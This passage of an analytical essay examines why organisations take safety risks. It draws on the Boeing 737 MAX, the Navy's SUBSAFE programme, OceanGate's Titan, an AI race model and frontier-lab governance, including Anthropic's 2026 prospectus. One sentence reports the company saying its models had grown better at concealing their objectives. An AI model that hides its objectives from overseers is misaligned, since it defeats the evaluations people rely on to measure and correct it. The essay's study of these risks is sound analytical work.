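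Boeing clearly had commercial reasons for re-engining the 737, avoiding simulator training, and describing MCAS in a way that would help avoid that training. Its reasons for other decisions are less certain. It expanded MCAS to solve a real handling problem found in testing, although it should then have properly repeated the safety analysis. Its engineers accepted a single sensor because they assumed that pilots would quickly recover from a fault, and investigators have not shown that anyone chose one sensor to save money. However, a Boeing engineer complained that managers had rejected a different safety system, an independent check on airspeed, partly because of its cost and its possible effect on training.

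Investigators also disagreed about the crews' role. Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors in the Lion Air crash, including the design, maintenance and the pilots' handling of the emergency. The US NTSB agreed that MCAS contributed to the Ethiopian crash but objected that the Ethiopian investigators had written too little about the crew's performance. It attributed the false reading to a probable bird strike, while the Ethiopian investigators attributed it to an electrical fault.

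Boeing maintained that the MAX had met the certification rules, and the FAA agreed. The committee took this as a sign that the rules were inadequate. In 2021 Boeing admitted in a settlement with prosecutors that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA, but a jury acquitted the chief technical pilot the next year. It is easier to argue that Boeing was reckless in the months after the first crash, when it knew that one faulty sensor could set off the software and kept the fleet flying.

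*What's the Equivalent of Grounding Planes in the Tech Sector?* (Rice, 2025) reviews a book by Darryl Campbell, a former Uber employee, that attributes the MAX crashes to managers who base decisions on financial abstractions. Campbell found the same habit at Uber. In October 2017 the company cut the human operators in each self-driving test car from two to one, so one person had to watch both the road and the computer. The following year one of its cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Arizona. Uber could see the saved salary immediately, but not what the second operator had been preventing. Campbell, too, selected cases that fit his argument.

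### Can structure protect safety work?

*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) sets out four conditions for controlling a hazardous system, based on the work of the engineer Nancy Leveson. Whoever is in control needs a goal, the ability to act, a way to observe the system and a sound model of how it behaves. A safety team with no power over releases lacks the ability to act, even if it can observe the system.

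The US Navy's SUBSAFE programme gives safety staff that ability. The Navy set it up in 1963 after the submarine Thresher sank with 129 people aboard. Project managers are responsible for cost and schedule, but they may choose only among designs that a separate technical authority has approved, and a separate safety office checks the evidence. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), Leveson reports that the Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, and one since. That one was the Scorpion, lost in 1968. Kroll and colleagues recount that the Navy had cut safety-critical work from an overhaul of the Scorpion to return it to service faster, although the cause of its loss is still disputed. SUBSAFE probably has the best record of any such arrangement, but submarines improved in other ways after 1963, and there was no comparison fleet without the programme.

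NASA also gave engineers more independence from its project managers after the loss of Columbia in 2003. It then flew 22 shuttle missions without another disaster, too few to show whether the change made flights safer. By the calculation used earlier for Challenger, that record is compatible with a risk of almost 13% per flight.

The evidence for requiring written answers to objections is weaker. At the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, an employee who disagrees with a safety decision can submit a formal objection. A panel reviews it, a senior manager has to reply in writing, and the employee can appeal. This makes a concern harder to ignore and leaves a record that investigators can check later, but it is difficult to show that the procedure has prevented accidents.

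Software companies already use site reliability engineering, a discipline associated with Google, to block releases. Leaders agree in advance how much downtime a service may have. If the service exceeds this "error budget", its developers postpone new features until it is stable again. Leaders can usually overrule the delay, but they then face a formal review, which discourages them from doing so. Kroll and colleagues argue that the system works because leaders commit to it in advance and because reliable services are in the company's long-term interest. When safety conflicts with a company's interests in both the short and the long term, they argue, outside forces such as regulation have to constrain the company.

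Kroll and colleagues also warn against treating a safety culture as something an organisation can install. An organisation can appoint an official critic and carry on as before. They cite experiments in which assigned devil's advocates had limited effect when they didn't believe what they were arguing. Real critics need independence, information, protection from retaliation and influence over the decision.

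Boeing's later history supports the warning. After the crashes, Boeing created a new safety organisation and changed who the delegated employees reported to. In February 2024 an expert panel required by Congress told the FAA that Boeing's senior managers and other staff still understood safety culture differently. The panel thought the new reporting lines had reduced the opportunities for retaliation but not removed them, because managers could still affect employees' pay and furlough rankings.

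### Who can stop a release at a frontier lab?

OpenAI has given a committee of its directors the power to delay a release over safety concerns. Under its April 2025 framework, an internal safety group makes recommendations, executives decide, and the committee oversees them. At Anthropic, under the policy in force in 2025, the chief executive and a designated safety officer made the final decision. Both companies therefore have someone with formal authority to block a model. Kroll and colleagues list safety reviews without veto power among the common failings of AI organisations, but they do not compare individual labs.

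According to itbb in *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, the February 2026 version of Anthropic's policy dropped the company's commitment to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and replaced it with non-binding goals, regular risk reports and some outside review. The risk reports can't block a release, whatever they contain. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, considers this an advantage because the people writing them have less reason to soften them.

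Anthropic's ownership gives its founders unusual freedom. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, they jointly control a single share with 50.1% of the ordinary votes. A separate Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the directors, but the founders and employees together can overrule it. Public shareholders will have no voice in how the company is run, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). The founders could therefore spend heavily on safety against investors' wishes. They could also go ahead with a dangerous model, and few people could stop them.

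Independent groups mostly rate the labs poorly. For the *AI Safety Index* of December 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, asked eight experts to grade eight companies using public documents and the companies' answers to a questionnaire. The experts gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+ and Google DeepMind a C, and gave no company better than a D for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe. SaferAI, another non-profit, scores companies' published risk management. It cut Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9 in October 2024, after the company replaced some numerical thresholds with qualitative ones, and to 1.7 a year later, according to itbb.

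These ratings depend heavily on what companies publish. A lab could raise its grade by writing better documents, and an outsider would have trouble telling whether the lab followed them.

Staff could say more about that, but there is little public evidence from them. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had signed an open letter asking the US government to help create a way to slow frontier development. The signatories chose themselves, so the letter does not show what typical employees think, or whether they can object safely at work. The research group METR interviewed Anthropic's staff in 2026, but mainly to learn how fast the company was advancing. A survey like Boeing's, which covered pressure and fear of reporting it, would be more useful, particularly if an outside body ran it and published the response rate.

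### What Anthropic told its investors

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic published its S-1, the prospectus for a sale of shares. In it, Anthropic warned that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and reduce revenue, as quoted by Tech Trenches, a blog critical of the company. Anthropic also disclosed that it had delayed the initial training of a new model by more than a month to better protect its models from theft.

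Skipping safety work can cost money too. The company might discover a dangerous ability only after release and have to "withdraw, retrain, or modify deployed models at significant expense", as quoted in The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports a warning that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. If so, people outside the company would bear much of the loss, and the company would have less financial reason to prevent it.

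Companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, and these warnings do not estimate what safety has cost. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* cites Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings, as saying that long lists are common. Still, the warnings do state that safety and revenue can conflict.

Anthropic's spending commitments add to the pressure. It owes roughly $450 billion for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years, according to The Wall Street Journal, and it can't cancel most of those agreements. Its revenue depends on how much customers use its models, so slower growth could leave it short of cash, as NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* explains. In September, unnamed sources told Reuters that Anthropic was considering a new release to counter OpenAI's momentum before the share sale. Its chief executive, Dario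 Amodei, had recently called for an industry-wide slowdown. One of the sources said Anthropic was evaluating the model's safety as part of that decision, according to The Standard's *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say*. Anthropic declined to comment.

Safety is also becoming harder to measure, which in Holmström and Milgrom's model makes the imbalance worse. Anthropic acknowledged in the prospectus that its models had become better at concealing their objectives and that it might become less able to measure their alignment, meaning how well they follow human intentions. In an earlier risk report, it said it was less confident than before in its assessment of an unreleased system, "Model 2", because its most concrete tests no longer detected improvements in ability. It had no plans at the time to release that model, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks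 rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic's revenue, by contrast, is easy to measure, and rose to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 from $1.2 billion a year earlier.

In a letter to prospective shareholders, quoted in Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, Anthropic's founders wrote that they had started the company "in large part" to help the world gain AI's benefits and avoid its dangers. Amodei says that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026 and probably gave up much of a several-month lead. On 30 November, after the shares had begun trading, he announced that the next model's initial training would start at least six weeks late. Tech Trenches objects that only Anthropic knows the original date and decides when the safety work is finished. The shares rose about 7% that morning,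 but index funds also had to buy them that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay.

Anthropic has also let some outsiders examine its work. METR concluded that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that METR had been free to reach its own conclusions and that he agreed with many of them. He accepted that Anthropic's heavy redactions made the work harder to check, but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help others develop AI faster.

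*Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, describes a public exchange in which the critic Nathan Calvin pointed to Anthropic's abandoned pause commitment and its huge computing deals. Amodei replied with a list of costly decisions, including the Mythos delay, strict filtering of biological information and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. Both lists can be accurate, because a company may give up a lot of money for safety when its leaders judge it worthwhile and still refuse a rule that would require it to do so when they don't.

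## Why do developers take risks that other people would refuse?

A company's leaders can decide how much money to give up for safety, but many of the people a mistake would hurt have no part in that decision. Those people might well refuse a risk that looks good to the developer, because the developer gets the gains but does not bear all the losses.

### Who pays when the gamble fails?

Shareholders in a limited company can generally lose only what they have invested. If the company does more damage than it can pay for, it goes bankrupt and its victims bear the rest. Suppose a project has a 90% chance of gaining 100 and a 10% chance of doing 2,000 of harm. Its expected value for society is 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 2,000 = −110. For a firm that can lose only 50, it is 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 50 = +85, so the firm goes ahead.

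Lawyers call someone who can't pay a court's full award "judgment proof". *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses how this changes behaviour. In one example, an electric utility with $100 million in assets builds a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses, because the utility can never pay more than it owns.

Such a firm also has too little reason to be careful. Suppose that effort costing 9 would cut the chance of disaster in the example from 10% to 5%. Society would gain 105, with 100 from avoided harm and 5 from extra earnings. The firm would gain only 7.5, which is less than 9, so it wouldn't make the effort.

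That result assumes strict liability, under which the firm pays for any harm it causes. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it failed to take proper care. The firm would then take the precaution, because doing so would remove its liability altogether, which is worth 10 to the firm. But it would still go ahead with a project that leaves society 14 worse off. Shavell found more generally that negligence rules give poor firms a stronger incentive to take care, but don't stop them from doing dangerous things too often. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* (MacMinn, 2002) showed that the comparison between the two rules depends on whether care takes effort, as Shavell assumed, or money.

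Compulsory insurance could help. In the example, a fair premium for full cover would be 200, far more than the project is expected to earn, so the firm would drop the project. But if the insurer can't observe how careful the firm is, a fully insured firm has no financial reason to take care. Governments could instead require firms to hold a minimum level of assets, but Shavell (2005) pointed out in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that this may shut out some firms that ought to be allowed to operate. Anthropic warned its investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover an AI catastrophe. If that is right, insurance is of limited use for the largest AI risks.

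There is some good evidence that firms respond to these incentives. In *The Limits of Limited Liability*, Pat Akey and Ian Appel (2021) studied a US Supreme Court decision that gave some parent companies more protection from the cost of cleaning up their subsidiaries' pollution. The affected subsidiaries increased their toxic emissions by 5% to 9%, apparently because they invested less in pollution control. The effect is real but not huge, and reputation, regulators and managers' consciences presumably limit it.

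A firm in the example can be reckless without being overconfident. It can know the odds perfectly and still take a risk that is justified only if it ignores most of the harm.

### A race in which safety costs speed

Competition can make developers take more risk even when a disaster would hurt them as much as anyone. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a race to build the first very powerful AI. It works as follows:

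- There are n teams. Each has a capability c, which chance sets anywhere between 0 and μ with equal likelihood.
- Each team chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins.
- The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.
- A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is "enmity". If e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

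The teams settle at a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can do better by changing its own choice alone. Consider a team that doesn't know anyone's capability, including its own. If it cuts safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth se to it, so it gains εse/μ. But it would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and those wins are now more dangerous, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost balance at

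s = μ/(en),

or at full safety if that figure is 1 or more. With two teams, maximum enmity and μ = 1, each chooses a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. Each team cuts corners because it has a smaller chance of winning anyway, so it has less to lose by making its own victory dangerous.

The other cases follow from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas. The table gives the chance of disaster at maximum enmity. Skimping on safety can make up for any gap in skill when μ is 1, but skill matters much more when μ is 10.

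| What each team knows | 2 teams, μ = 1 | 5 teams, μ = 1 | 2 teams, μ = 10 | 5 teams, μ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No one's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 67% | 83% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 10% | 22% |

More rivals usually mean more danger, but not always. If each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams take risks. If skill also matters a lot, the winner is less likely to be a weak team when the field is larger, so five teams are safer than two.

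Knowing rivals' capabilities can be dangerous because the leader then knows how close the next team is. Suppose the leader is ahead by Δ in capability and the enmity between teams is e. The team behind could overtake it only by accepting a safety level Δ lower than the leader's. That stops being worthwhile once the leader's safety level falls to Δ/e, so the leader settles there. If the lead is 0.2 and enmity is at its maximum of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2 and wins with an 80% chance of disaster. When enmity and the importance of skill are both low, though, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own.

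The model leaves out a lot. It has one race with one winner, and every team dislikes every other equally. Teams can't build reputations, learn from accidents or answer to regulators. Precautions only slow a team down, though real customers may prefer a safer product. The model also omits people outside the race, and with them the judgment-proof problem, which would presumably increase the danger. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledged several of these simplifications and thought the model was still useful. It explains why careful teams might choose dangerously little safety, but its percentages aren't forecasts for real companies.

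### Do people race this way?

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 people play a related game online in pairs. In each round, each player chose safe or unsafe development. Safe development moved them forward one step, while unsafe development moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a one in five chance of ending after each further round. The player who had gone furthest won a prize of 100 units. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game. The chance of a setback grew with the share of rounds the winner had played unsafely, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

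The predictions the researchers registered in advance failed. Players chose unsafe development about as often with a maximum risk of 90% as with 60%, and a separate test of their appetite for risk didn't predict their choices. When the researchers then looked for other patterns, their clearest finding was that players copied each other. Among players who were level with their rival and had just played safe, the odds of playing unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just played unsafe as if the rival had played safe.

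The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. Players who were behind chose unsafe development more often, but this link was barely significant in one version of the full statistical analysis and not significant in another. It also depended on what the player had done in the previous round. Fernández Domingos and Han say these results are exploratory and do not establish cause and effect.

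The experiment doesn't test the more surprising results of the 2013 model either, because every game had two players who could see each other's progress. A better test would vary the number of rivals and what they know. It could also let setbacks harm a third person, since in this game they could harm only the player who took the risk.

### Overconfident leaders and failing projects

Some of the risk comes from the people in charge. In *Who Makes Acquisitions?*, Ulrike Malmendier and Geoffrey Tate (2008) looked for overconfidence in how chief executives of large American companies handled their own money. Executives' wealth and careers already depend heavily on one company, so they should usually cash in valuable stock options well before they expire. Malmendier and Tate classed those who kept them to the end as overconfident. These executives' odds of making an acquisition were 65% higher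 than those of other executives, and their companies' shares fell by about 0.9% on average around the announcement, compared with 0.12% for the others.

This finding has held up fairly well, but its meaning is less settled. An executive might keep options because he likes risk or knows something good about the company. Malmendier and Tate checked for inside knowledge and used a separate measure based on how the press described each executive, with similar results. Boards may also choose bold leaders when they already want to expand. Boldness isn't always bad for a company, either. *Are Overconfident CEOs Better Innovators?* (David Hirshleifer, Angie Low and Siew Hong Teoh, 2012) found that such executives got more patents from the same research spending, though only in innovative industries. None of this research measured physical danger to outsiders.

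Leaders may also find it hard to abandon a failing project that they started. In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), Barry Staw asked 240 business students to play the financial vice president of a company. Half of them chose which of two divisions would get 10 million dollars for research, and the others read that someone else had chosen. All of them then read that the chosen division had done well or badly, and split another 20 million dollars between the two. Students who had made the first choice and seen it fail gave the chosen division about 13 million dollars on average, while every other group gave it less than 10 million. A struggling division's need for money can't explain the gap, because students who had not made the choice saw the same bad results and gave less.

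Later results were mixed. J. Scott Armstrong, Nicole Coviello and Barbara Safranek (1993), in *Escalation Bias*, ran seven comparisons with 365 people making marketing decisions and found little sign of escalation. Dustin Sleesman and colleagues (2012), in *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy*, pooled a much larger body of research and found that people responsible for the original decision tended to invest more, but that many other things also mattered. It seems reasonable to expect some escalation, but not to assume that it is why a particular leader persists.

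### How OceanGate took its risks

The Titan submersible is a useful test of these explanations because Stockton Rush, the chief executive of OceanGate, which operated it, died aboard. He could not have been relying on limited liability to protect him from death, and no close rival was racing him to take passengers to the Titanic. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025) describes something closer to overconfidence, combined with money troubles and very little to restrain him.

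OceanGate tested the design, but not nearly enough. According to the U.S. Coast Guard, it had the final hull tested at a deep-ocean test facility, but the hull made only 11 test dives at sea, none deeper than 170 metres, before it took passengers to the Titanic. These figures come from the Coast Guard report's chapter on safety culture, which Aerossurance's *OceanGate Titan* reproduces. OceanGate also included the 49 dives of an earlier, scrapped hull in its count, which made the new hull look far better proven than it was.

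Builders of submersibles usually ask a classification society, an independent body that checks vessels against engineering rules, to examine the design. Rush claimed that these societies held back innovation. The Titan never had their approval, and no country had registered it. Governments made it too easy to operate without either. The International Maritime Organization has published guidelines for passenger submersibles, but they bind operators only where a country has written them into law. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada found that Canada's transport department knew the Titan was operating from a Canadian port but didn't know that it was unregistered, and never inspected it.

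People warned Rush repeatedly. In January 2018 David Lochridge, OceanGate's director of marine operations, wrote a critical inspection report on the first hull and asked for evidence that it was sound. At a meeting that OceanGate recorded, Rush said Lochridge's idea of the correct way to work was "fundamentally opposite of the approach that I want to take". The company fired Lochridge soon afterwards. In March the Marine Technology Society, a professional body, warned Rush that his approach could have "catastrophic" results. Lochridge also complained to the federal agency for workplace safety, which did not investigate in time. The U.S. Coast Guard called this a missed opportunity and thought early action might have made OceanGate follow the rules or give up its Titanic plans.

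The remaining staff learned from the dismissals to keep quiet. In 2022 a contractor raised concerns about navigation and about the loud bang that passengers had heard in the hull. A director told her that she had "a bad attitude" and lacked "an explorer mindset", and OceanGate sent her home before her contract ended. Witnesses said that Rush mostly used meetings of the company's board to tell members what he planned to do.

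Rush took smaller risks in the same way. He had his crew fasten the 3,500-pound front dome with four bolts instead of the 18 in the design because it was quicker. In 2021 the bolts sheared as a ship hauled the Titan aboard, and the dome fell off. On a dive that July, he resisted dropping a tray of weights to start the ascent and proposed waiting on the seabed for up to 24 hours instead, because OceanGate had no spare tray and losing this one might disrupt later trips. According to The Jerusalem Post, he also set all the alert thresholds on the hull's monitoring system himself and refused to allow an audible alarm.

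Rush's decision to build a second carbon-fibre hull after the first cracked looks rather like Staw's students putting more money into a failed division. But that is a guess about his motives, and replacing a damaged part isn't irrational in itself. The financial pressure is better documented. By 2023 the company was asking employees to go without pay temporarily, and some customers had paid for their dives years earlier.

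OceanGate's passengers weren't in the same position as Rush. They chose to go, and the U.S. Coast Guard's *Titan Submersible Marine Board of Investigation* page lists a waiver and release of liability among the exhibits. But consent to a risk means little if the operator has misdescribed it. The Coast Guard found that Rush's claims about the Titan's strength gave passengers a false sense of safety. Some might well have refused the dive if they had known how few tests the hull had been through.

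### When is a dangerous gamble reasonable?

Many engineers would object that nobody builds anything new without failures. SpaceX, the American rocket company, crashed several boosters in 2015 and 2016 while trying to land them on unmanned barges. Each booster had already done its main job, so the company mostly lost hardware it would otherwise have thrown away, and it collected data that later helped it land boosters routinely. Its engineers would probably have taken longer and learned less if they had done more analysis on paper instead.

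Caution can also lead to deaths. Joseph Lau and colleagues (1992), in *Cumulative Meta-Analysis of Therapeutic Trials for Myocardial Infarction*, combined the results of trials of clot-dissolving drugs for heart attacks in the order the trials finished. By 1973, eight trials with 2,432 patients showed that the drugs saved lives. Researchers enrolled more than 34,000 more patients in trials through 1988, and the overall estimate hardly changed. Many patients in those years died without a treatment that would have helped them. The delay was partly due to a failure to combine existing evidence rather than to excessive caution, but a rule that always favours waiting would cause the same kind of harm.

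A project can risk failure, even fatal failure, without being reckless. It matters whether the developers have limited the possible loss, whether the people exposed to it know about it and have agreed, and whether the developers could learn the same thing more safely. SpaceX's barge landings did well by these standards, but the Titan's passenger dives did badly, because OceanGate could have sent the hull down repeatedly without people in it and looked for damage.

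Flying without a crew doesn't by itself make a test safe for other people. In January 2025 a SpaceX Starship rocket broke up over the Caribbean with nobody aboard, and airliners had to change course to avoid the debris. Jason Neubauer, who chaired the inquiry into the Titan submersible, wanted stronger oversight that still left "a pathway for innovation", according to the U.S. Coast Guard. These standards are harder to apply to frontier AI, because a developer may not know how to limit the damage from a faulty model, and most of the people exposed to it have never agreed to the risk.

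### A request to slow down together

In July 2026, employees of frontier labs asked the US government to help slow development in the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*. Each lab could slow down alone, and Anthropic has delayed some training, but the race model helps explain why the signatories asked for a common arrangement.

The two equally matched teams from before each have a safety level of one half. Each has a 25% chance of building a successful AI, and the chance of disaster is 50%. If only one team moves to complete safety, its chance of winning falls from 50% to 12.5%. It would now succeed whenever it won, but its chance of success still halves, from 25% to 12.5%. The chance of disaster falls only to about 44%, because the less careful team now usually wins. If both teams move to complete safety, disaster can't happen and each has a 50% chance of success. Both would be better off,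 but neither can bring this about alone.

Armstrong and colleagues suggested addressing this problem through agreements, joint projects and more trust between teams. Companies can't easily bind one another to an agreement, but a government could bind the companies it regulates. The US government cannot bind labs in other countries, however, and the problem would partly remain if any serious rival stayed outside the agreement. Inspectors would also have to check that companies were complying, and their reports might reveal how close the rivals were. In the model, that knowledge usually makes a race more dangerous if the agreement later collapses. Armstrong and colleagues also noted that secrecy makes it harder to build the trust an agreement needs.

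## What do speed and scale do to the ability to correct mistakes?

The danger from a fault depends on how many people it reaches and how long it lasts, and faster development can make either of these better or worse. The AI workers who asked for a slowdown assumed that slower development would be safer, which seems plausible because people need time to find and fix faults. But some organisations change their products many times a day and rarely have a serious failure, while some very slow projects go badly wrong.

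### How much harm a fault does before someone fixes it

A simple formula gives a rough estimate:

harm before correction = harm per use × uses per day × correction delay

The correction delay is the time from when a fault starts until people have noticed it, decided what to do and removed it. Suppose a new version of a chatbot gives dangerous advice in 1 of every 10,000 uses, and people use it 100 million times a day. It then gives dangerous advice 10,000 times a day, or 50,000 times in total if the company goes back to the old version after five days. If the company had sent only 1% of its traffic to the new version, the total over the same five days would have been 500.

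The figure of 500 is a bit optimistic, because a fault that affects fewer people is also harder to notice. Suppose the company spots the pattern only after 2,000 bad answers and then needs four days to decide and act. At full traffic, it notices within five hours, and the total is 42,000 bad answers. At 1% of traffic, it takes 20 days to notice, and the total is 2,400. Limiting exposure still prevents most of the harm, but it cuts the total by a factor of about 17 instead of 100.

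Even a fast fix can come too late if a product reaches everyone at once. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike withdrew a faulty update after 78 minutes, but the update had already crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers.

The formula works only when the harm stops once the company removes the fault. A stolen copy of an AI model can go on causing harm after that because nobody can recall it, and a computer worm keeps spreading by itself. For harms like these, preventing the first case matters much more than responding quickly.

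### When the technology grows during the delay

The formula also treats the technology as fixed while people work out what to do. If its capability doubles every T months, a delay of L months multiplies that capability by 2^(L/T). With a doubling time of four months, a regulator who takes eight months to respond to a problem will face systems four times as capable as the ones that caused it. If the doubling time falls to two months, the same delay makes them 16 times as capable. The regulator would have to respond within four months to keep the increase to a factor of four.

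| Delay | Growth if capability doubles every 4 months | Growth if it doubles every 2 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 1.08 times | 1.17 times |
| 6 weeks | 1.27 times | 1.61 times |
| 3 months | 1.68 times | 2.83 times |
| 8 months | 4 times | 16 times |

"Capability" could mean something like the length of the tasks that an AI system can finish on its own. A system that manages tasks four times as long isn't necessarily four times as dangerous. The danger might hardly change for a year and then jump when the system becomes able to do one particular thing, such as break into a well-defended network. Safeguards may also improve in the meantime. Still, growth in capability makes Collingridge's dilemma worse, because people's understanding of a technology may be out of date by the time they reach it.

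### Are some accidents inevitable?

In a large system, faults can also combine. The American sociologist Charles Perrow made this the basis of *Normal Accidents* (1984), which he wrote after studying the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. He argued that some systems will have serious accidents sooner or later, however careful their operators are, because of two properties:

- Complex interaction: parts of the system affect one another in ways that the designers did not plan and the operators can't easily see or understand.
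- Tight coupling: one step follows another quickly and in a fixed order, with little slack, so a problem spreads before anyone can intervene.

A university is complex but loosely coupled, because confusion in one department rarely stops another from teaching. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple. A nuclear power station is both complex and tightly coupled.

At Three Mile Island, the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped. Backup pumps started, but someone had left the valves on their pipes closed after maintenance, and a tag hid one of the lights that would have warned the operators. Then the relief valve stuck open, while a light on the control panel suggested that it had closed. All of this happened in less than a minute. The plant had a defence against each of these failures, but together they confused the operators, who took more than two hours to stop the leak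 through the valve.

Perrow thought that adding safety devices could backfire, because each device brings new interactions. He also thought that a system's tight coupling requires strict central control, because there is no time to improvise, while its complexity requires people on the spot who can use their own judgement. He doubted that any organisation could do both, and concluded that society should give up nuclear power and nuclear weapons.

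Gene Rochlin, Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, thought they had found organisations that could do both. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987) describes US Navy aircraft carriers, where jets land about once a minute on a short deck crowded with fuel and weapons. The ships have a strict hierarchy, but at busy moments authority passes to whoever knows most about the immediate problem. Even the most junior person on deck can stop a landing. Crews train constantly, check one another's work and get credit for reporting their own mistakes. In one well-known case, a seaman reported losing a tool on the deck. The ship sent its airborne planes to bases on land until the crew found the tool, and the seaman received a commendation.

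Scott Sagan, a political scientist, tested both theories on the US nuclear forces in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). The forces had never started a war by accident, as the Berkeley group's theory would predict. But Sagan found a long list of near misses in the records. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, a guard at a base in Minnesota shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and raised the alarm. Because of a wiring fault, the alarm at an airfield in Wisconsin sent pilots running to nuclear-armed aircraft, and an officer had to drive onto the runway to stop them. Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory fitted the record better.

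I don't think either side can claim to have won, and neither theory is easy to test.

Perrow gave no way to measure complexity or coupling, and a long run without an accident may only mean that one is still to come. The Berkeley group chose organisations that already had good records, so they couldn't show that the practices they admired had caused those records. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Nancy Leveson and colleagues, 2009) objected that many of these organisations ran systems that were less tightly coupled than they looked. Air traffic control is safe partly because its designers keep aircraft miles apart, which gives controllers time to correct a mistake.

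That objection is useful because it means designers can choose to build in slack. The carriers' methods may be harder to copy, because their crews had decades of practice with equipment that changed slowly, while a frontier lab replaces its main product every few months.

### What happens to very large projects

Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish economic geographer, has spent decades comparing the costs of big projects with their forecasts. He, Mette Skamris Holm and Søren Buhl studied 258 transport projects in 20 countries for *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (2002). Almost nine in ten cost more than planned. The average overrun was 28%, and forecasts had not improved in 70 years.

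His later database covers more than 16,000 projects in 136 countries. Flyvbjerg and the journalist Dan Gardner report in *How Big Things Get Done* (2023) that only 8.5% of them met both their budget and their schedule, and 0.5% also delivered the promised benefits. The results vary enormously by type:

| Type of project | Average cost overrun | Share with an overrun of 50% or more |
|---|---|---|
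| Olympic Games | 157% | 76% |
| Nuclear power | 120% | 55% |
| Information technology | 73% | 18% |
| Rail | 39% | 28% |
| Wind power | 13% | 7% |
| Solar power | 1% | 2% |

The average cost overrun is misleading for information technology projects. Most stayed within 50% of their budgets, but the other 18% overran by an average of 447%. A company could run several such projects without a large overrun and then badly underestimate what the next one might cost.

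Flyvbjerg and Gardner think modular design explains much of the difference between solar and nuclear power. A solar farm consists of thousands of identical panels, so workers can learn from the first few, and a faulty panel affects little else. A nuclear station produces nothing until its builders have finished a very large unit, so they get few chances to learn. This fits Collingridge's warning about large units and long lead times. A long construction period also leaves more time for inflation, elections and other surprises, so Flyvbjerg and Gardner advise planning slowly and then building fast.

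But solar panels are also simpler than nuclear stations, and regulators sometimes changed the safety rules for nuclear stations during construction, so modularity isn't the only difference. Identical parts can also share faults. A design fault in a solar panel would affect every panel of that type, and a fault in an AI model is present in every copy the company runs. Software gets the safety benefit of modularity only if its operators can change or switch off one part without affecting the rest.

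Flyvbjerg's remedy for bad forecasts is to start from what happened to similar projects, which Kahneman and his colleague Amos Tversky had called taking an outside view. The planner lists how far comparable projects overran, then raises her own estimate until she can accept the remaining chance of an overrun. According to British government guidance from 2004, half of past rail projects had gone over budget by more than 40%, and a fifth by more than 57%. A proposed Edinburgh tram line with a basic estimate of £255 million therefore needed a budget of £357 million for an even chance of staying within it, or about £400 million for a four in five chance.

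AI developers could use the same method to estimate how long safety work will take or how often a safeguard will fail after launch. But the method depends on comparable past cases, and there are few for the most advanced models.

Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui dispute Flyvbjerg's account in *Debunking Fake News in a Post-Truth Era* (2018). One of their objections is that he measures overruns from the government's early decision to build. Governments often add stations or change the route after that, so part of the overrun is the price of a different project. Flyvbjerg and colleagues replied in *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun* (2018) that the early estimate is the right one to use because politicians rely on it when they decide whether to build. The choice of starting date affects the measured size of the overruns and who deserves blame for them. It probably matters less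 for the contrast between solar and nuclear power, which is huge, but outsiders can't fully check that because the database isn't public.

### Schedule pressure and the loss of Columbia

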